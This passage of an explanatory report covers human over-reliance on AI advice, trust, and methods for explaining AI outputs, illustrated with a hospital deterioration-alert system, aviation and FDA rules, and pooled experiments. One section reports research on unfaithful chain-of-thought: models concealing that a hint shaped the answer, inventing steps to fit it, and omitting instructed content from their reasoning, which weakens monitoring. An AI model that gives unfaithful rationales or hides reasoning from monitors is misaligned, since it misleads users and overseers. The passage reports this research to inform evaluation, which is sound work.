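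The example assumes that doctors never abandon a right answer that the AI shares, and never find the right answer when both they and the AI are wrong at first. The second assumption is slightly pessimistic. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), trivia teams working with AI reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither the humans nor the AI had it at first. At that rate, each doctor would get less than one more case right. The example also counts all errors equally, which is a more serious simplification because missing a deteriorating patient is usually worse than checking a healthy one.

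Over-reliance has no agreed formula, so readers need to know what the researchers divided by to interpret a figure for it. Doctor A gives up a right answer for a wrong one three times. That is 6% of the 50 disagreements, which is how Raees and Papangelis define the rate, but 20% of the 15 cases where only the doctor was right at first. If over-reliance means ending up with the AI's wrong answer for any reason, the rate is 60%, because A does so in 18 of the 30 cases where the advice was wrong.

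A hospital may find these measures hard to use in ordinary work. Nurses do not normally record a judgement before an alert arrives, and making them do so would change how they work. The hospital also needs to know the right answer, which prompt treatment can hide. Even with 200 cases, only 15 count towards the self-reliance score. If a doctor keeps their own judgement in 12 of those, the 95% interval for the score runs from about 0.55 to 0.93.

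Published results also have gaps. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used novices as participants, and about a third simulated the AI. Most treated the advice as simply right or wrong. But an AI-written summary of a patient's history might be accurate except for one missing allergy, and recording only whether a careful doctor accepted or rejected it would miss how the doctor used it.

### More trust, more over-reliance

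The loan experiment by He and colleagues shows how much the results of these measures can differ. Participants judged ten applications, each with 11 facts about the applicant. They decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right in seven of the ten.

All five groups saw the recommendation, but the explanations differed. One group got none, and another had a dashboard with five explanation tools, such as a ranking of the factors behind the recommendation. A third used the same tools through a scripted chat, and a fourth had a version of that chat that steered people back to the factors they had named as important. The fifth could type questions to a chatbot running on GPT-4.

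| Explanation | Switching rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy | Average minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 57% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 58% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 |
| Steered chat | 57% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 57% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 |

All four kinds of explanation made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer, and less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Only the scripted chat produced a statistically significant improvement in relative AI reliance over no explanation. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group scored below the AI's 70%. When people had first disagreed with the AI, their final answers were correct between 42% and 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

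People who reported more trust in the AI tended to over-rely on it. They were somewhat better at accepting right advice (a correlation of 0.15) but somewhat worse at rejecting wrong advice (a correlation of −0.20 with relative self-reliance). The two tendencies offset each other, and trust had no significant relationship with accuracy when people initially disagreed with the AI. These correlations are weak, so trust scores would be of little use for identifying individuals who over-rely, and we cannot tell from them whether trust caused the over-reliance.

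The GPT-4 group had the lowest relative self-reliance of all, but the questionnaire would not have shown this, because the group's trust scores were, if anything, slightly lower than those of the other groups with explanations. The group also spent the longest on the study, at 62 minutes. A manager might have taken this as a sign of careful checking, although some of the time presumably went on typing questions and waiting for replies.

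Testing people's knowledge of the AI predicted their final accuracy better than asking about their trust in it. The test compared the three factors each person named as most important with the factors that had most influenced the AI. A closer match correlated with higher final accuracy (0.33), but also with lower self-reliance.

He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who have explored an explanation think they understand the AI better than they do. That would fit the results, but the experiment did not test it directly. The participants were online workers who earned a bonus of five pence per right answer, and each saw only three wrong recommendations. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after planning the rest of the study, and newer models may produce different explanations. Pooled studies give a better estimate of the average effect of explanations,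 but one experiment is enough to show that trust, time spent and agreement can all look good while people lose the ability to resist bad advice.

### How trust forms, falls and recovers

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, treats calibrated trust as the best possible result of a process. A survey in the first week of use may therefore measure trust that is still changing.

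Before people have used a system, their trust depends on its reputation, gossip and their experience of similar technology. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that support trust after that: the system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. Trust that rests on only one of these can be fragile. For example, a nurse who trusts a ward's alert system only because it has been right so far has little reason to keep trusting it after a week of false alerts, unless the nurse also knows that a loose sensor causes them.

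Early experience can mislead people even when the system works as designed. If one alert in six is correct, and alerts are independent of each other, the chance that a new nurse's first five alerts are all false is

(5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

Two nurses on the same ward could therefore reach opposite opinions of the system within days, and both would be reporting their experience honestly.

The trivia tournament shows how people respond to visible errors. Gor and colleagues had 23 experienced players compete in teams, each with two AI teammates. In one part of the game, an AI could answer by itself before the moderator had finished reading a question, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer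 was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on, but the timing was often poor. Compared with a perfect strategy based on knowing every question in advance, 73% of mutings came too late, after the AI may already have lost points. Another 18% came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a 20-question game. No real team could have matched that strategy, but the errors in both directions suggest that people need more than a few visible mistakes to judge when to stop relying on a system.

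Muting an AI hides its answers, so good answers cannot restore users' trust. Similarly, a nurse who has stopped opening alerts may not notice that an update has improved them. In the tournament, teams still saw a muted AI's suggestions in another part of the game, where they discussed each question before answering. They could use those suggestions even if they distrusted the timing of its answers.

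That continued contact may have helped players choose between the AIs. When a team's two AIs disagreed, players chose the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. Their sessions lasted about two hours, and they got prompt feedback on their answers. Doctors may wait until the next day to learn whether a warning was correct, or may never find out, so their training has to include some practice with prompt feedback.

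Other people's actions can also help restore confidence. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, which did not use AI, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the packing. The army then required each machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed, which helped to restore confidence. Balis and O'Neill (2022) describe the case in *Trust in AI*, a study of military command for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

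The rule gave supervisors an excellent reason to be careful, but one safe jump is very weak evidence that the parachutes are reliable. If one parachute in a thousand were faulty, a supervisor would still land safely 999 times out of 1,000. Similarly, when a hospital relies on a respected doctor to vouch for its warning system, staff may trust the system more without learning much about whether it works.

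### Trust in the output, the data, the process and the organisation

Balis and O'Neill divide trust in military AI into five "trust points" that can rise and fall separately, so a low trust score does not show what people distrust.

Output trust is trust in the result itself. A commander can check an AI's report of where friendly forces are, but can't check its estimate of what the enemy intends in the same way. It may therefore be reasonable to trust one kind of answer from a system and premature to trust another. Commanders may also reject a good output because it contradicts what they already believe, as some do with intelligence from human analysts.

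Data trust is trust in what goes into the system. An enemy may plant false information or flood the system with irrelevant material. In a hospital, the data can be bad without anyone tampering with it. The emergency physician at Emory who complained of "garbage" in the vital signs distrusted the inputs, so a more accurate model would not have addressed the complaint.

Process trust covers both how the AI handles the data and how the people around it work. Early users of military AI often know its developers, and their trust in them carries over to the technology. Balis and O'Neill expect this to fade as use spreads and fewer users know the developers. They also warn against depending too heavily on explanations, because militaries that insist on them may have to do without more powerful systems. Haas and colleagues cite a similar distinction between trust in the people involved and trust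 in the technology in the diagnosis of rare diseases.

Organisational trust is trust in the institution around the system, including its command structure, training and leadership. Balis and O'Neill consider this the hardest kind to build and arguably the most important. An officer might accept that a recommendation is sound but doubt that headquarters can act on it in time.

The fifth point, deployment trust, is trust in the decision to use AI for a given purpose. It can be lacking even when the technology is capable. NASA underused its early Mars rovers' ability to act autonomously because it worried about the consequences of a failure, and relied on large teams of engineers to direct them closely.

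Balis and O'Neill describe the five kinds of trust as multiplicative, so that if one is zero, overall trust is zero. Multiplying five scores of 0.9 would give an overall score of only 0.59. Their study draws on published work and expert interviews, so the multiplication is better read as a rule of thumb than as a measured result. It also seems too strict in some cases, since a commander who distrusts an AI's process may still act on an output that a scout can confirm.

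For the ward system, the hospital could replace "Do you trust it?" with separate questions about whether the readings are accurate, whether the software weighs them sensibly, whether its alerts are usually right, and whether the hospital will support a nurse who acts on an alert. It could then check the answers against sensor records, test results and its own handling of past incidents. If nurses doubt only the readings, and the records show the sensors often fail, the hospital should fix the sensors before trying to change anyone's attitude to AI.

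## Deciding what to explain, to whom and by what method

Suppose the hospital finds that nurses open the ward system's alerts and then search the patient's record for what caused them. They need an explanation, but the supplier may offer only the kind its software produces most easily, such as a chart of the factors behind each score. It is better to start with the decisions people have to make and work out what information would help with each.

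### Start from the decision

The hospital can list each of the system's outputs, who acts on it, how long they have and what they could check in that time.

| Output | Who acts on it | Time available | What they could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert for one patient | Ward nurse | A few minutes | The patient, the sensor, the latest readings |
| Risk score in a request to move a patient | Doctor | Perhaps half an hour | The trend, the blood results, the patient's history |
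| No alert | Ward nurse | Until the next round of observations | Whether the readings reached the software |
| Monthly summary of alerts and outcomes | Medical director | Days or weeks | A sample of patient records |

An explanation helps a nurse most if it points to something worth checking. For example, "Heart rate up from 85 to 120 since noon" is a reason to take the patient's pulse by hand. A list of forty weighted variables might describe the calculation more fully, but nobody could act on it in a few minutes.

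The list of outputs to explain should include the absence of an alert, because staff may take it as reassurance. If the software has received no blood pressure reading for six hours, the nurse needs to know that, and a chart explaining the patient's low score could hide the problem. Other outputs may need no explanation. For example, a nurse can confirm a reminder about overdue observations by glancing at the record.

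### End users, authorisers, patients and investigators

The medical director, who authorises the system, has to judge how it behaves across thousands of patients, so a chart for one patient is little help. Error rates for different patient groups would be more useful, as would a description of when the system fails and evidence that its explanations are accurate. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking what a system should not be used for, and whether the role it leaves to people is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

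If a hospital decides not to move a patient to intensive care, the patient may want to know whether the decision rests on a mistake and whom to ask for a review. The patient may also be the only person who can spot the mistake, such as a medicine on their record that they stopped taking last month. They could spot it from a plain list of the facts behind the decision, but not from a percentage.

After something goes wrong, an investigator needs a record of what happened. In aviation, EASA wants companies to record enough data to reconstruct the sequence of a system's inputs and outputs and its interactions with the user, including any breakdown in communication between them. Recording should start automatically, before or when the system does. On a hospital ward, the record would include the readings the software received, its version number, what appeared on the screen and what the nurse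 did next. If the hospital generates an explanation a month later, after an update, it may describe a different model from the one that was running at the time.

### What EASA expects of an explanation

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024), on machine learning in aviation, includes objectives for explanations. EASA calls the paper a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. The paper separates the explanations that developers and investigators need from operational explainability (objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19), which is the system's capacity to give end users usable explanations during their work.

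Under EXP-10, the applicant (the company seeking approval) should describe the need for explanation of each output that matters to the user's task. The hospital's list of outputs is a simple way to do this. The next seven objectives cover five attributes of a good explanation.

An explanation is understandable (EXP-11) if it is clear and unambiguous and the user can make sense of it in the context of the task. The ward system's unexplained score of 30 would fail this test.

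An explanation is relevant (EXP-12) if the user can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA says it might include the system's goal, the weight of each factor, any trade-offs and the sources of the data. In EASA's example of data sources, two pilots need to know that they are using the same source of weather information. A nurse might similarly need to know whether a blood pressure reading came from the bedside monitor or from a colleague who typed it in.

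EASA wants an explanation's level of abstraction, meaning its amount of detail (EXP-13 and EXP-14), to depend on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. A novice may need more detail than an expert, and anyone may need less in an emergency. Where the system allows customisation, users should be able to adjust the detail themselves. EASA is probably right that people who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, but a nurse who trusts the system too much is also unlikely to ask for more detail, so the advice on trust should be applied with some care.

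Timeliness (EXP-15 and EXP-16) covers when the explanation appears and whether users can ask for more. Some of the explanation can come before the work begins, because a trained user can often work out why the system did something. EASA calls this "latent explainability". If a system can lower an aircraft's undercarriage, the crew should know before it does so, because this affects how the aircraft performs. But in a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and would leave it until afterwards.

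EASA covers validity (EXP-17) in one sentence: the applicant should ensure that the specified explanation is valid. It suggests ways to meet the objectives for the other four attributes but not for this one. This is a serious gap because an explanation can be clear, relevant, brief and prompt but still false.

The last two objectives concern the system's limits. User training should include procedures for responding when the software indicates that its inputs are outside the conditions it was designed for or its confidence is low (EXP-18). Users should also be warned of unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19). Such a warning may well lower their trust. EASA accepts that an explanation that reveals a malfunction will not improve trust, which is the right result when the aim is calibrated trust.

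### More authority, different explanations

The need for explanation also depends on how much the system does by itself. EASA's Issue 02 describes six levels:

| Level | What the AI does | EASA's example | What the end user needs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds information without changing the work | Better display of nearby aircraft | No more than with existing systems |
| 1B | Assists a decision | Suggests the best diversion | Enough to support the user's decision |
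| 2A | Cooperates under a fixed division of tasks | Configures the aircraft for its approach | What the system has decided or done |
| 2B | Collaborates and shares strategies | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A | Works independently unless overridden | One person manages several drones | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B | Works with no end user | Fully autonomous flight | Nothing, as there is no end user |

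The ward system is roughly at Level 1B. If the hospital let it summon the intensive care team itself, under a nurse's supervision, it would move to Level 2, and the nurse would need to know before the team set off. At Level 3B the end user no longer needs an explanation, but authorisers and investigators still do. Their explanations may have to be better, because nobody would have been watching if the system went wrong.

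EASA released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement, it adds guidance on Level 3, where the end user may be remote or absent, and extends the technical scope to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (working with explicit rules and logic). The announcement mentions no change to the explainability objectives. EASA still called the new issue "proposed" in its September paper, so a team can plan around the Issue 02 objectives for now, but should compare them with the new text before quoting them in an application.

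### Models simple enough to read

The most direct way to explain a system is to use a model that people can follow. An early-warning score might give a patient three points for very fast breathing and two for low blood pressure, and raise an alert at five. A nurse can recalculate the score by hand, and the explanation is always accurate because it consists of the same rules the model uses.

Users can also spot faults in a simple model. Suppose patients with a certain chronic illness deteriorated less often because staff watched them more closely. A risk score fitted to past records might subtract points for having the illness. A doctor who saw the minus sign would object, but the same pattern inside a large neural network could go unnoticed.

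A visible calculation may still give people too much confidence in the numbers that go into it. A score also quickly becomes hard to follow as terms are added, and few nurses could follow one with 200. And a simple model may be less accurate, which was Balis and O'Neill's worry about militaries that insist on explanations. The hospital can measure any loss of accuracy by running both models on its own records. If the simple one catches almost as many deteriorating patients with no more false alerts, the hospital has little reason to buy the other.

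### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a prediction among its inputs, or features. The heart clinicians whom Haas and colleagues interviewed liked charts showing this breakdown. A common method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the gains from a joint effort among the participants.

Suppose the ward system uses only heart rate and lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when the body's tissues are short of oxygen. The average patient's estimated risk is 10%. For one patient, the estimate is 25% with the lactate result alone, 15% with the heart rate alone and 40% with both. That leaves 30 percentage points above the average to divide between the two features.

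How much each feature adds depends on which comes first:

| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then heart rate | 25 − 10 = 15 | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| Heart rate, then lactate | 40 − 15 = 25 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

A feature's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds to the estimate across all possible orders of adding the features. Lactate adds 15 points on its own and heart rate adds 5. Combining them adds another 10, which the method splits equally, so lactate gets 20 points and heart rate gets 10. The shares always add up to the difference between the patient's estimate and the baseline. Ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders, so software usually avoids calculating every one.

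The nurse learns that lactate contributed most to the score, and can check whether the blood sample is recent and belongs to the right patient. But the 10 points attributed to heart rate are easy to misread, even as a description of how the software calculates the estimate. If the heart rate returned to its baseline value, the estimate would fall by 15 points, from 40% to 25%.

The shares describe how the software's estimate responds to its inputs, so they also do not show what is making the patient ill. A feature can predict deterioration without causing it. For example, an infection may be raising both the lactate and the heart rate. A drug that slowed the heart would lower the score without treating the infection, and it could do harm if the fast heartbeat was maintaining the patient's blood pressure. In some hospitals, a lactate order might itself predict deterioration because doctors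 order the test when they are worried, but cancelling the test would not make patients safer.

The shares also depend on the baseline. To make an estimate from "lactate alone", the software fills in heart rate with values from a comparison group. If the hospital compared this patient with intensive care patients, whose average estimate might be 35%, only five points would be left to divide. The chart would look quite different, even though the patient and the model were the same.

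### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. If the ward system raises an alert at 30%, the software could show the nurse that a normal heart rate would have lowered the estimate to 25% and prevented the alert. This is useful if the heart rate sensor might be loose. But a normal lactate would also have prevented the alert, by lowering the estimate to 15%, so showing only one counterfactual can hide another that is equally true.

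Counterfactuals suit people who want to challenge a decision or get a different one next time. A bank could tell a rejected loan applicant how much less they would have needed to borrow to be approved. The change has to be something the person can make, so "if you were ten years younger" is no help. Applicants may also take a counterfactual as a promise, though the bank could change its model before they reapply. In medicine, people may mistake a counterfactual for treatment advice and try to improve a patient's risk score by lowering the heart rate, without treating the illness behind it.

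Another approach is to show similar past cases and their outcomes. Doctors already reason from earlier patients, so this needs little training. However, if three of the five most similar patients deteriorated, the 95% interval for the risk runs from about 23% to 88%. The software's measure of similarity may also omit something a doctor considers decisive, such as recent surgery. And some of the five patients may have stayed well because a nurse intervened early, which would make the new patient's condition seem less dangerous than it is.

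### Confidence estimates and cited sources

A confidence estimate is the probability a system gives that its output is correct. It can help a busy user decide which outputs to check first. Out of 100 outputs with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct, and a hospital can test this against its records. It should test each ward separately, because the estimates can be right on average across the hospital but too high on some wards and too low on others.

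An AI's confidence can be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs, as with the trivia AI that was 90% sure of "Willy Wonka". People can also easily confuse confidence with risk. A 40% risk of deterioration might come from a complete set of readings or from a record with half the blood results missing, and the nurse should treat the two differently. Telling the nurse which results are missing may be more useful than adding a confidence percentage.

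Systems that use language models can cite sources for their recommendations, such as a treatment guideline. A doctor can then check whether the source exists, supports the recommendation and applies to the patient. The last check is the easiest to skip, but a real, accurately quoted guideline may be for adults when the patient is a child. A citation also does not prove that the source influenced the answer, since the software may have found it afterwards.

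### Written rationales and faithfulness

Language models can also explain themselves in prose. Many write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering, and some products show users these steps or a summary. This is probably the easiest kind of explanation to read, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not accurately reflect how the model produced the output.

Faithfulness is a concern with other methods too. Some tools explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs for similar patients, so the explanation describes the simpler model rather than the original. Written rationales can be even less faithful, because the model can produce a sensible argument for an answer it reached in another way. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, in which information passes from the question through the written steps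 to the answer, from unfaithful reasoning, in which some of it bypasses those steps.

Researchers test whether a model's rationale reveals what influenced its answer by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that suggests an answer. When the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its rationale mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The paper also describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps that arrived at 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had started from the hint and invented an intermediate value to fit.

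In medicine, a hint might be a referral letter that suggests pneumonia. A language model could take the diagnosis from the letter but justify it by the patient's cough and temperature. The doctor would then mistake the model's answer for an independent second opinion.

Those percentages come from models that were current in early 2025 and may not hold for products on sale now. Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate the problem, and accept that a rationale can be faithful without listing every internal computation. Studies summarised in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in steps, are more faithful than other language models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get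 the answer right.

Newer models have less need to write out their working. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote no working when it solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models had managed only six-minute problems.

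The Institute also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These models were following explicit instructions, and the report has no figures on how often models omit content in ordinary use. The maths results mean that a strong model can answer harder questions without relying on the steps a user might read, but they don't show that its medical rationales are false.

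OpenAI expects this to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models become better at reasoning without written steps as their basic ability to predict text improves, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. A hospital that has tested one version of a product should therefore repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

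The test can be simple. The hospital could take 200 old cases, add a misleading opinion from a colleague to each, and count how often the answer changes and, when it does, how often the rationale mentions the opinion. It could also reverse a fact cited as decisive in the rationale and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the fact was probably not decisive. Similar checks work for attribution charts, and would provide some of the evidence of validity that EASA wants but does not describe.

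An authoriser should be ready to ask for such evidence, because researchers often treat written reasoning as proof of transparency. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025 and found that about 22% made claims that depend on the written steps being faithful, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. If the rationale is that a patient meets three conditions in a named guideline, the doctor can check all three without knowing how the model arrived at them. But the doctor can't infer from this that the model will reason the same way about the next patient. To find out why the model failed, an investigator needs a faithful explanation or has to experiment on the model's inputs instead.

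### When the law depends on the explanation

In the United States, the explanation can help determine whether software is legally a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets a statute. Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, provided the software meets four criteria:

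1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

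The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, specifying the required inputs and their quality, and explaining in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or corrupted data. The FDA also warns against information overload and suggests putting the most useful information first.

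One of its examples is software that lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure. The developer names the practice guidelines behind the list, and the software shows how the patient matches their criteria and whether any expected information was missing. The doctor also has enough time and training to understand the guidelines. A chatbot that wrote a fluent justification for its choice of treatment, but gave the doctor no way to trace it to a guideline or study, would be much less likely to meet the criterion.

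Whether users have time to review an explanation matters as much as its content. The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that this limit used to be part of the third criterion, and that the FDA has still not defined "time critical".

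In the FDA's examples, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it does regulate the same software if the prediction covers the next 24 hours. It also regulates software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide an immediate escalation of care. The ward system, which predicts twelve hours ahead and prompts nurses to call a doctor, would therefore almost certainly be a device, however good its explanations. If it used a continuous stream of data from bedside monitors, it would also fail the first criterion.

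Software that fails a criterion counts as a device. It is not banned, but the FDA may require evidence before it goes on sale. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device even if it explains those recommendations clearly.

The fourth criterion is that the software is intended to let doctors review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to see whether they have met this criterion, but even when they have, a doctor may still accept a recommendation without reviewing it.

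## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can meet every regulatory criterion without improving people's decisions. To find out whether the ward system's explanations help, the hospital has to compare the decisions nurses make with and without them.

### Three groups, and cases the AI gets wrong

The smallest useful experiment randomly assigns people to three groups that judge the same cases. One group works alone, one sees the AI's output, and one sees the output with an explanation. Suppose a hospital runs this experiment on old patient records, and the groups judge 70%, 78% and 79% of cases correctly. A supplier who compared only the first and last groups could report that "explainable AI" had raised accuracy by nine percentage points, even though eight of those points came from the output and one from the explanation.

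Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran this experiment with 300 online workers. Half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and half predicted whether people had a high income. The AI's accuracy was about 69% on reoffending and 84% on income. Its explanation was a short rule listing the facts that were enough to determine its prediction. On income, people who saw the AI's predictions did better than people working alone, but adding the explanation made no significant difference. On reoffending, neither the predictions alone nor the predictions with explanations made a significant difference. The income results would have looked like a clear success for explanations if the researchers had left out the group that saw only predictions.

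The people in the experiment also have to do the real task. In earlier work that Alufaisan and colleagues cite, the same kind of rule made people faster and more accurate at predicting a model's output, which is a different skill from deciding whether that output is right.

The test cases have to include some that the AI gets wrong. Otherwise, an explanation that makes people more likely to defer to the AI will look like one that improves their judgment. For example, in 100 yes-or-no cases where a nurse and the system disagree, nurses might switch to the system's answer 50% of the time without an explanation and 70% of the time with one, whether or not the system is right.

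| Cases where the system is right | Nurses right without explanation | Nurses right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 50 | 62 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 of 100 | 50 | 38 |

The explanation is useless for telling good output from bad in all three rows, yet it appears to add 12 correct decisions in the first row and remove 12 in the last. As AI systems improve, explanations that merely persuade users to accept the output will score better in tests of overall accuracy, while making the remaining errors harder to catch. The hospital should therefore report results separately for correct and incorrect outputs. It can then weight the two results by the error rate it expects on its own wards.

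### Pooled results on trust and accuracy

The most common argument for explanations is that they build trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. They call this "moderate" in the abstract, but on the paper's own scale a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability would account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust.

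Even a strong correlation between explainability and trust would not show that explanations improve decisions. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires, which don't show whether people rely on the right outputs. The other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, whose results are hard to turn into a correlation. And a good explanation of a bad system ought to reduce trust. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, who write that models people can read "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them".

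The best current summary of the evidence on decisions is a meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It pools 33 studies in which people chose between set options, such as whether a review was genuine or fake. It reports effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 means that the average scores of two groups differ by as much as individual scores typically vary around their group's average.

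| Comparison | Effect on accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation against AI output alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, leaving out studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about 11 percentage points. On that scale, AI with explanations makes people nearly six points more accurate than they are alone, and about one of those points comes from the explanation. That point could still be worth having, since it would mean ten more correct decisions in every 1,000, but Haag's analysis doesn't count the time people spend reading the explanations.

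The true benefit may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as poorly described randomisation or the exclusion of participants after the experiment had begun. Compared with AI output alone, explanations had an effect of 0.28 in the studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Only four studies were at high risk, so the 0.28 is a rough figure. In the comparison with no AI, the studies at lower risk of bias found the larger benefit.

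The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11, similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, with wide intervals for the last two. If an explanation isn't improving decisions, a hospital therefore has little reason to expect that switching to another type will help.

A single hospital can realistically find out whether its explanations make a large difference or do serious harm, but not whether they add one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, an experiment needs roughly 15.7 ÷ *d*² people in each. Detecting the 0.52 difference between explained AI and no AI therefore takes 58 people per group, while detecting the 0.09 that the explanation adds takes more than 1,900. The experiment would need fewer people if each nurse judged some cases with the explanation and some without,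 but what they learn from one set may carry over to the other, which is why Haag left such studies out.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

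Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people classified photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging which of the AI's answers to reject. AI now outperforms people at far more tasks than it did in 2023, so the hotel review result is probably the better guide to what happens today. On the emergency department cases in Microsoft's October 2026 study, for example, doctors scored 47% without the AI and the AI scored 80%, so an explanation would have had to help doctors find the errors of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

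*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the experiments in all 74 papers and found that explanations were associated with better joint performance when participants learned afterwards whether they had been right, and with worse performance when they didn't. People may need that feedback to learn what the explanation of a wrong answer looks like. But the analysis compares separate experiments that also differ in other ways. Alufaisan and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every case, and the explanations still made no significant difference.

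### What people do with an explanation

Researchers have run several recent experiments on why explanations change so little. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype that suggests changes to a ward's shift plan. Twelve of the 16 participants were ward managers or their assistants, and the other four were nurses. Each wore eye-tracking glasses and saw six suggestions with a brief reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

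Most of those who engaged with the reasons found them useful, and five said the reasons made them more willing to act. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 out of six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without. Their confidence in their decisions was 5.75 out of 7 with reasons and 5.69 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest effect, and it did not score whether the accepted suggestions were good.

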